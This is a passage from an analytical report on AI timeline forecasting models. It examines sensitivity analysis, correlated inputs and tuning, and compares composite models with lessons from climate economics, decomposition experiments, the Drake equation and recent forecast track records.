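The earlier Monte Carlo illustration, with a gap of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude and growth of 3.6x to 10.7x a year, can be worked out exactly. The dates have a standard deviation of 3.6 years. Growth accounts for 60% of the variance and the gap for 39%. The last 1% comes from interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Learning the true growth rate would cut the standard deviation to about 2.3 years.

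Here, one-at-a-time analysis would have given nearly the same answer. It fails badly when two inputs matter only together. Suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year without AI's help. Let *a* be the extra yearly growth that AI's research could add, and *b* the fraction of it that survives as improvements get harder to find:

**T = 12 ÷ (0.5 + a × b)**

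| | Diminishing returns cancel the extra research (b = 0) | The extra research counts in full (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AI does no research (a = 0) | 24 years | 24 years |
| AI's research could add 0.5 a year (a = 0.5) | 24 years | 12 years |

A modeller whose best guess is the top left cell sees no effect from changing *a* or *b* alone and concludes that neither input matters, but one who starts from the bottom right concludes that each moves the date by twelve years. If all four cells are equally likely, the variance-based method assigns a third of the variance to *a*, a third to *b* and a third to their interaction. The total-effect index is two-thirds for each input, because it adds the input's interactions to its own share.

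Published models contain milder cases of one input's effect depending on another. In Kwa's eight-parameter model, the median is still 2034 when research gets harder quickly (a β of 0.9), and METR concludes that a date after 2036 would also require slow automation. The effect of the required time horizon likewise depends on the curvature of the time horizon trend.

Inputs can also constrain one another. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy gives a takeoff of five years with his best guess for every input, but a median of three years in the Monte Carlo simulation. The gap between partial and full automation can't be larger than the distance from present AI to full automation. Runs in which full automation is close to present AI must therefore have a small gap, which lowers the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the takeoff to about four years. The other one-year reduction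 comes from runs in which AI automates research more easily than other work. Changing one input at a time around the best guess would reveal neither effect.

### How forecasters have tested their models

Epoch AI described the parameter test on the Full Takeoff Model's website as "a superficial sensitivity analysis". METR's test of Kwa's model is better than the one-at-a-time method because it fixes one parameter and draws the others at random. This is the first step in calculating a first-order index, though METR's graphs show median dates rather than each parameter's share of the variance.

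The AI Futures Project also uses Monte Carlo filtering, which Saltelli and colleagues count as a global technique. The modeller selects the runs with a certain outcome and checks which inputs are unusual in them. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project selected the runs in which a Superhuman Coder arrived in 2027. In 35% of these, AI's self-improvement after full automation accelerated about as strongly as in the AI 2027 model or more so, compared with 17% of all runs. Some parameters speed up progress both before and after the Superhuman Coder, and the builders deliberately correlated others. The standard variance calculation assumes independent inputs, so it would need changes to work on this model.

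Other fields are not much better. In the final version of the review, Saltelli and Aleksankina and their co-authors judged that 42% of the highly cited papers they examined failed to explore the inputs properly. One explanation they discuss is that an honest analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range, which tempts modellers to narrow the inputs to make the result look more useful. Another is that changing many inputs together often makes a model crash or malfunction, though they consider this an advantage because it exposes errors. titotal found a bug in the AI 2027 model in a similar way, by running it backward.

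Scott Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten that Cotra might have noticed the importance of algorithmic progress through a formal sensitivity analysis, if she had used distributions for her growth rates. This would have worked only if the distributions were wide enough. Her own inputs imply that effective compute grows between 2.3x and 2.6x a year. With that range in the one-line model and the same gap of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, growth accounts for 7% of the variance and the gap for 93%, which would have been a reason to keep studying the anchors. With the range of 3.6x to 10.7x, growth accounts for 60%. Overconfident ranges make a sensitivity analysis overconfident too, so someone other than the modeller should choose or at least check them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions scrutinise influential timeline models adversarially, as is done with climate models.

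### One model with other people's inputs

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute came close to such a check in 2023. They kept the computing requirement from Epoch AI's Direct Approach model but replaced its figures for spending and algorithms with forecasts from their 2022 tournament.

| Input or result | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
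| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 1.6x to 4.5x | 1.2x to 1.6x | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Present cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Growth in spending changed the date most, closely followed by progress in algorithms. The superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, made the spending forecasts that were furthest from what happened. By Crox's figures, spending has grown about 150% a year, which is above even Epoch AI's range. The comparison is slightly unfair to the tournament's forecasters, because their spending figures are averages up to 2050 and could include a boom followed by a long plateau.

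Differences in inputs explain only part of the disagreement. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when run with the superforecasters' own figures, but their median answer was 3.75% when the organisers asked them for the probability directly.

In the same model, the threshold can also matter as much as growth. The threshold comes from an imagined test in which a judge reads scientific text and tries to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. The forecaster must choose how much text the AI has to produce without detection, and how many times as much text a human judge needs as a perfect one. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied both numbers. Requiring the AI to produce ten times as much text moved the median from 2033 to 2057. Assuming that human judges need only two to five times as much text as perfect ones, instead of roughly 7 to 430 times, moved it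 to 2076.

The 24-year shift is for one order of magnitude of text, while the slope of 1.8 years in the one-line model is for one order of magnitude of computation, so the two figures don't conflict. In the scaling law behind the Direct Approach, a language model's remaining error falls very slowly as computation grows, so fooling the judge for ten times as much text takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more computation. Each order of magnitude of computation therefore shifts the date by less than four years. That is still twice the slope in the one-line model, partly because spending growth in the Direct Approach eventually reaches a ceiling.

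Convergence Analysis found that changing inputs to favour earlier dates had little effect, and no median fell before 2025. The model rules out requirements that companies have already met, which leaves little room for earlier dates. A one-at-a-time test can therefore make an input look unimportant if the modeller moves it only in that direction.

### The models side by side

The table gives the input with the largest tested effect on each model's date. The Direct Approach has two rows because the two tests covered different inputs.

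| Model | Input | Range tried | Date | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, simplified, medium horizon | Algorithmic progress | Cotra's rate, or 3x a year with no ceiling | 2044 to 2033 | Judged, starting from one paper |
| Direct Approach | Growth in spending and algorithms | Epoch AI's figures or the superforecasters' | 2036 to 2065 | Past trends measured, future judged |
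| Direct Approach | Slowness of human judges | About 7 to 430 times, or 2 to 5 times | 2033 to 2076 | Judged |
| Full Takeoff Model | Computation for full automation | 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP, with a wider gap at the top | 2038 to 2050 | Judged |
| AI 2027, time horizon extension | Curvature of the trend | Each doubling 10% shorter, or all equal | January 2027 to September 2028 | Judged |
| AI Futures Model | Curvature of the trend | The values METR considered | 2028 to 2049 | Judged |
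| Three-parameter uplift model | Present uplift | 2x or 1.04x | May 2028 to April 2030 | Measured, with conflicting results |
| Kwa's eight-parameter model | Speed at which effective compute becomes automation | 1/v of 1.5 or 4.2 | End of 2028 to early 2038 | Judged |

The shifts in years don't show which models are more reliable, because the models forecast different milestones and use different kinds of ranges. Some ranges reflect what forecasters actually believe, while Convergence Analysis called its assumption about judges the most extreme it tested. The table omits The Uncertain Future and the "under 1%" estimate, which give no dates, and GATE, whose date comes from a single set of parameters.

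Growth rates, curvature and the speed of automation account for five of the eight rows. The other three inputs set the distance to the threshold, and two of them had to vary by many orders of magnitude of computation to move the date so far, six for Davidson and about eight for the human judges. In Kwa's model, the speed of automation belongs to both groups, because it affects how strongly AI feeds back into research and also sets the distance. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation takes 3.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the fast end of his range and 9.3 at the slow end. Most of the input's effect comes from this distance, since AI's help with research has little effect on Kwa's date.

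Feedback mattered more in Davidson's model and the AI 2027 model, and its importance also depends on what is being forecast. In the AI Futures Model, the date of an Automated Coder is most sensitive to curvature, while the time from then to superintelligence is most sensitive to how quickly AI's research taste improves.

Forecasters set most of these influential inputs by judgement, and curvature shows why they are hard to measure. Suppose a forecaster has three evenly spaced readings of the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, each with an independent error of the same typical size. The growth rate comes from the difference between the first and last readings. The curvature comes from the change between two successive differences, so its typical error is about 3.5 times that of the growth rate. When the forecaster extrapolates, the effect of an error in the growth rate grows in proportion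 to the time ahead, while the effect of an error in the curvature grows with the square of that time. In a forecast four intervals beyond the middle reading, the curvature contributes about seven times as much error as the growth rate.

Feedback is hard to estimate because the data arrive late. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift than time horizons if someone had run a good uplift study every six months for the past few years. METR's note on Kwa's model suggests estimating v with the same kind of repeated study and with two cheaper methods: giving older AI systems the work that people now hand to newer ones, and counting how many research tasks AI takes over each year.

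## Weaknesses common to composite forecasting models

Regular uplift studies would reduce the uncertainty in some of the most important inputs. But a forecaster with good data can still use the wrong equation, leave out a disruption such as a war, or choose the remaining inputs to fit a date they already believe. Composite models in other fields have the same weaknesses, and in some of those fields estimates can be checked against known answers. Researchers there have also tested the method's premise, that people estimate better when they break a question into parts.

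### Experiments on estimating in parts

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon randomly gave 151 people either a direct question, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970, or the same question split into smaller ones. People did better with the smaller questions, especially when they knew little about the subject.

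*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) found that the benefit of decomposition depends on the question. The researchers recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities with known true values. Some people guessed each quantity directly, while others estimated components that multiply to give it. The error is a ratio, so a guess of half or double the true value has an error of 2. The table shows seven of the ten quantities.

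| Quantity | True value | Typical error, direct | Typical error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Yearly immigrants from Argentina to the US | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
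| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For the six quantities in the millions or above, estimating in parts cut the median error ratio from about 27 to about 8. MacGregor and Armstrong called this a 20-fold improvement, but they had subtracted the ratios instead of dividing them. For the four smaller quantities, estimating in parts raised the median error ratio from about 3 to about 10.

They concluded that splitting an estimate into parts helps if the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction. If two components are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Splitting failed on the Argentine question because people were as unsure about each part as about the answer, so multiplying the parts added to the error.

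Timeline models meet these conditions unevenly. Growth in spending is easier to estimate than a date, because forecasters have data on it. But the computation needed for human-level AI is no easier to estimate than the date. The medians of Cotra's anchors ranged from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, while most people's direct guesses at the date fall within a century. Breaking the question into parts also helped in the experiment because it spared people from estimating very large numbers. A timeline model does the opposite, replacing an estimate of a modest number of years with estimates of quantities such as 10^35 FLOP.

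The experiments don't establish whether breaking a problem into parts would help experts forecast a future technology like AI, because they tested the public on known facts. Some of the gain may also have come from extra thought, since people who worked in parts took longer on each problem and were therefore given half as many.

### When the equation is a guess

Climate economists use composite models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The models turn emissions into warming, warming into lost output, and future losses into a present value. One well-known model calculates the share of output that survives a warming of T degrees as:

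**share remaining = 1 ÷ (1 + a × T + b × T²)**

The economist Robert Pindyck complains that no theory or data supports this equation. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) points out that the last term could just as well contain the cube of T. Suppose two modellers both set a to zero and expect three degrees of warming to reduce output by 3%. At six degrees, the modeller who squares T gets a loss of 11% and the one who cubes it gets 20%. A Monte Carlo simulation varies a and b but keeps the exponent fixed. Pindyck thinks we learn nothing from running one on an arbitrary equation.

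Timeline models have the same problem when they extrapolate beyond the observed data. For example, two curves that titotal fitted to METR's time horizons matched the past data almost equally well but then diverged. The AI Futures Project conceded in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would show that AI could replace a company's programmers. If none would, any finite value a forecaster enters for the required horizon is wrong.

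Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, defend the climate models. They accept that the uncertainty is large and will last, but expect research to reduce it. Economists had begun to estimate damages from year-to-year changes in the weather, and from property values along the paths of hurricanes. They also describe how a US government working group avoided relying on one set of equations by running three models, each under five scenarios with 10,000 random draws, and pooling the 150,000 results for each discount rate. One of the three consistently produced lower damage estimates than the others, so readers could see that the choice of model mattered.

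This is good practice, but it covers only equations that someone has already written and can't correct a mistake that all three models share. The group also gave the models equal weight, without judging which was most credible.

Pindyck would replace large climate-economy models with expert opinion and simple arithmetic. Experts would estimate the chance of a few catastrophic losses, such as a 20% chance of losing a tenth of GDP, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. Metcalf and Stock reply that regulators need a number from a process that others can repeat and update. In 2008, a federal court ruled that the value of carbon damages was "certainly not zero" after a US agency left them out of a fuel economy rule because it considered them too uncertain.

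Lifland defended his "least bad" model in much the same way. This defence is stronger for regulators, who have to put a figure in a cost-benefit calculation, than for people planning around AI, who can often act on a wide range of dates.

### What distributions can fix

The Drake equation is a composite model in which distributions made a large difference. It estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy humans could detect, by multiplying seven factors:

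**civilisations = stars formed per year × share with planets × habitable planets per system × share that develop life × share of those that develop intelligence × share of those that are detectable × years a civilisation stays detectable**

Many published calculations give a large number of alien civilizations, yet astronomers have found none. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everyone was.

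*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor. It begins with a simplified example in which nine factors are multiplied to give the chance of a civilisation at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2.

- With the middle value, 0.1, for every factor, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44.
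- With a random draw for each factor, the average is still 100 civilisations, but a few very full galaxies account for much of it. The median is only about nine, and 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

For the real Drake equation, Sandberg and colleagues first drew each factor at random from the published estimates, which gave a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They then used their own ranges, the widest of which was for how often life begins. It had a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude because chemists know so little about the process. With these ranges, the mean was 27 million civilisations, the median was about a third of one, and the chance that humanity is alone rose to 52%, so finding no sign of others is not very surprising.

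Cotra's fixed growth rates distorted her forecast in a similar way, by making early dates look too unlikely.

Pindyck thinks putting distributions on a model's inputs achieves nothing, while Sandberg and colleagues think it removes the Fermi paradox. Both can be right because their equations differ. The Drake equation is true almost by definition, so only the values of its seven factors are in doubt. The climate damage equation, however, could be wrong whatever numbers go into it. In the one-line timeline model, the division is not in doubt, but the assumption that human-level AI arrives at a fixed level of effective compute is a guess.

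Even with the Drake equation, the modeler has to choose the probability distributions for the inputs. Pindyck notes that distributions with the same mean and variance can still give very different results. Someone whose uncertainty about how often life begins spanned five orders of magnitude instead of 50 would find an empty galaxy more surprising.

### Inputs that move together

Sandberg and colleagues sampled each factor independently and acknowledged that this could affect their results. They tested two possible links between factors, life spreading from planet to planet and radiation bursts that sterilise many planets at once, and found modest effects. Links between inputs can matter far more in a timeline model that has only a few.

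We can test this by rerunning the Monte Carlo illustration from near the start of this report, changing only how the draws are paired. The gap in 2020 still ranges from 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, and effective compute still grows by 3.6x to 10.7x a year.

| How the gap and growth are linked | Middle 80% of dates | Width |
|---|---|---|
| A larger gap always comes with slower growth | late 2029 to late 2043 | 14 years |
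| No link | early 2031 to late 2040 | nearly 10 years |
| A larger gap always comes with faster growth | late 2034 to late 2035 | just over 1 year |

The median is early 2035 in every row. The first link widens the spread because when one input is worse than expected, the other tends to be worse too. This would happen if human-level ability turned out to be subtler than expected, so that it required more computation and better algorithms took longer to find. In the last row, the errors cancel. For example, if a forecaster sets the gap as a multiple of recent progress, overestimating recent algorithmic gains would make both the gap and the growth rate too large.

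Real links between inputs are weaker than these, but a modeller who draws inputs independently assumes there are none. The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that estimates made by multiplying parts are especially sensitive to correlated errors.

### Inputs that lead back to an expected answer

William Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern's recommendations implied more than $200. They used different models, but Pindyck attributes most of the difference to the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 5% a year, $100 of damage a century from now is worth 76 cents today. At 1%, it is worth $37. Economists have respectable arguments for both low and high rates, so a modeller who already favours strict or lenient policy can choose a rate that supports it. Pindyck says that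 once the rate is chosen, a model is hardly needed.

AI forecasters have similar freedom in choosing a value for present coding uplift, because Kokotajlo's sources for it ranged from 1.04x to 4x. With his other inputs unchanged, the three-parameter model gives a date of April 2030 for the lower figure and September 2027 for the higher one, so a forecaster who expects either date can cite a source for the uplift figure that produces it.

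A modeller who gets a surprising date will look for a mistake and probably find something to adjust, while one who gets the expected date has less reason to look. After several rounds, the model's forecast matches the date the modeller expected, even if the modeller was honest and every adjustment was reasonable.

Readers can at least see the model's number and replace it. Unaided forecasts have biases too, and they have no inputs for readers to inspect. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis, based on limited data, which found that people tend to predict that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they make the prediction.

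### Missing causes and shifting milestones

In the early 1970s, the *Limits to Growth* computer models forecast that the world would run short of oil, metals and other resources, and its economies would then shrink. According to Pindyck, the models ignored the effect of prices. As a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, people use less of it, and companies look for substitutes and new deposits. Over the next forty years, the real prices of most resources fell.

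No distribution over the inputs could have revealed this, because the inputs did not include prices. Timeline models have similar gaps. GATE does not account for a shortage of training data, and Lifland and colleagues assume that no government slows AI down. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2030 if nothing interferes, and a forecaster sees a 25% chance of a war or law that would delay it past that year. The overall chance is then 45%, so readers who overlook the condition will be 15 percentage points too confident. Omitted causes can also bring a date forward, as an international race might.

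Modellers can't include everything, but they can state what they left out and forecast it separately. Sarma and colleagues suggest asking how the arrival date would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. The answers would also help governments, which can influence some of those conditions.

A related weakness is that a model may forecast a different event from the one its readers have in mind. For instance, readers may take a date for 99% automation of AI research as a date for human-level AI. Wording made a large difference in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and in an earlier one. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and 120 years for AI that outperforms people at all jobs, although the two questions were meant to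 be logically equivalent.

Unlike vague surveys, forecasting websites need criteria that someone can check. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the websites' dates too early, because a narrow target is easier to reach. The best remedy is to publish dates for several milestones, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on the definition.

### Why precise numbers are hard to question

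In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council put the social cost of carbon at between $1 and $100 a ton and said only order-of-magnitude estimates seemed warranted. Metcalf and Stock found this unsatisfactory because agencies could not use it in their calculations. A year later, the government's working group published a central figure of $26 for emissions in 2020, which it raised to $42 by 2016. The group also published $12 and $62 for other discount rates, and $123 for the worst 5% of cases. But a bill introduced in Congress in 2014 proposed a single starting fee of $42.

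Pindyck thinks that complicated models make this worse because few people can check them, and that people trusted *Limits to Growth* partly because its model ran on a computer. Very large numbers are especially hard to question. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that a misprint in the 1975 paper changed the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station from 66.5 million to 66.5 billion. Later papers repeated the figure, and nobody queried it. A thousandfold error in a training requirement of 10^35 FLOP would be no easier to notice.

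Breaking an estimate into parts does not seem to make people more confident in it. In the 1994 experiment, people who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, while people who worked in parts expected 33%. Both groups were far too confident, since only 11% and 9%, respectively, were that close. The false precision may therefore come less from the modeller than from people who repeat the central figure without its range.

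### Testing a forecast before the event

No one can say how often a given timeline model is right, because nobody has yet observed human-level AI. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. Even the arrival of human-level AI would be a weak test. If one model gives a 70% chance of arrival by 2030 and another gives 35%, an arrival by then favours the first by only two to one, and the test can't be repeated.

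In a backtest, the modeller enters only old data and checks the result against later events. This can test how a model treats growth in spending or algorithms, but it can't yet test much of how the model treats feedback from AI research.

Independent replication is also scarce. Sarma and colleagues report that no one has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model, or stress-tested either by trying to break it. Crox, titotal and other critics re-ran published code, which can expose bugs and doubtful inputs. A separate team that built its own model from the same evidence would also test the equations. Kwa's small model is only a partial example because he borrowed much of its structure from the larger one.

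Forecasters can score a model's inputs and intermediate predictions before they can score its arrival date. Scoring Cotra's inputs after five years showed that her figure for algorithmic progress was too low. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked within a year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was about 20 points too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters also underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

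Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores support only part of a timeline. Two people could both have predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they disagree about what that score implies for the automation of work.

### Composite models against surveys and judgement

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened over the following eighteen months.

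| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
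| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in late 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Events that the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted. Todd attributes his own errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster trend since 2024 would last. He had often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one.

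This record does not show that composite models forecast well. The figures in *AI 2027* came mostly from its authors' judgement, and they wrote the scenario before they finished their timelines models. Cotra's composite model predicted much slower progress than occurred. Eighteen months of fast progress also favour anyone who leans toward fast forecasts, whatever their method. The questions concern benchmarks and revenue, while some definitions of human-level AI require something closer to a large effect on GDP or employment. Most forecasters correctly expected little such effect so far.

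The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which both groups expected more from AI than they had nine months earlier. Asked to assume that AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2100, the median expert predicted this would happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

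By contrast, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI must match the best human experts, a harder standard than the panel's, so the difference in definitions can't explain the gap. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the panel answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. The forecasts also rest on different conditions, because Lifland and colleagues excluded a deliberate slowdown and the panel's question, as worded, did not.

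Neither date has arrived, so the comparison can't show which method is better. The panel's poor record on benchmarks is a reason to expect its dates to be too late, but forecasters who misjudge test scores may still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate. The panel's move toward earlier dates doesn't confirm the models either, because panellists may have read them.

Experts also disagree widely. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey by the same panel gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical challenges, by 2040. Another quarter gave it 30% or less. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems in September 2026. A median doesn't show this disagreement, and researchers can trace it to particular beliefs with a composite model but not with a survey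 that records only dates.

### Practices that help

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a test that a forecaster can apply before building a model. The forecaster estimates a range for the whole and for each part, then uses the parts only if their ranges, and the range of the combined answer, are narrower than the range for the whole. This also gives the forecaster a direct estimate on record to compare with the model's result.

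Published code lets other people find mistakes, as titotal did. Metcalf and Stock praise Nordhaus for posting his climate model on his website, and they also want any official estimate to be reviewed by experts and updated regularly. Publishing code does not help much if nobody has time to check it, so funders may need to pay for reviews.

To avoid tuning, forecasters can record their inputs before they see the date the model produces. If they then change an input, they can publish both results and the reason. The AI Futures Project already registers yearly predictions in advance, and in August 2026 it partly managed to do the same with its model inputs.

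Running several models with different structures shows how much the forecast depends on the choice of equations, provided the structures differ in more than their details. Three models that use the same forecast of chip supplies count as only one test of that forecast. When two inputs are linked, a modeller can ask for an estimate of one conditional on the other, such as how fast algorithms would improve if human-level AI required 10^38 FLOP. If nobody can answer, the modeller can run the simulation once with no link and once with a strong link, and publish the spread of results from each.

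Finally, forecasters can publish the model's result separately from their own adjustments, as Lifland does. If he later changes the forecast, readers can check whether he changed the model or his adjustment for what the model leaves out.
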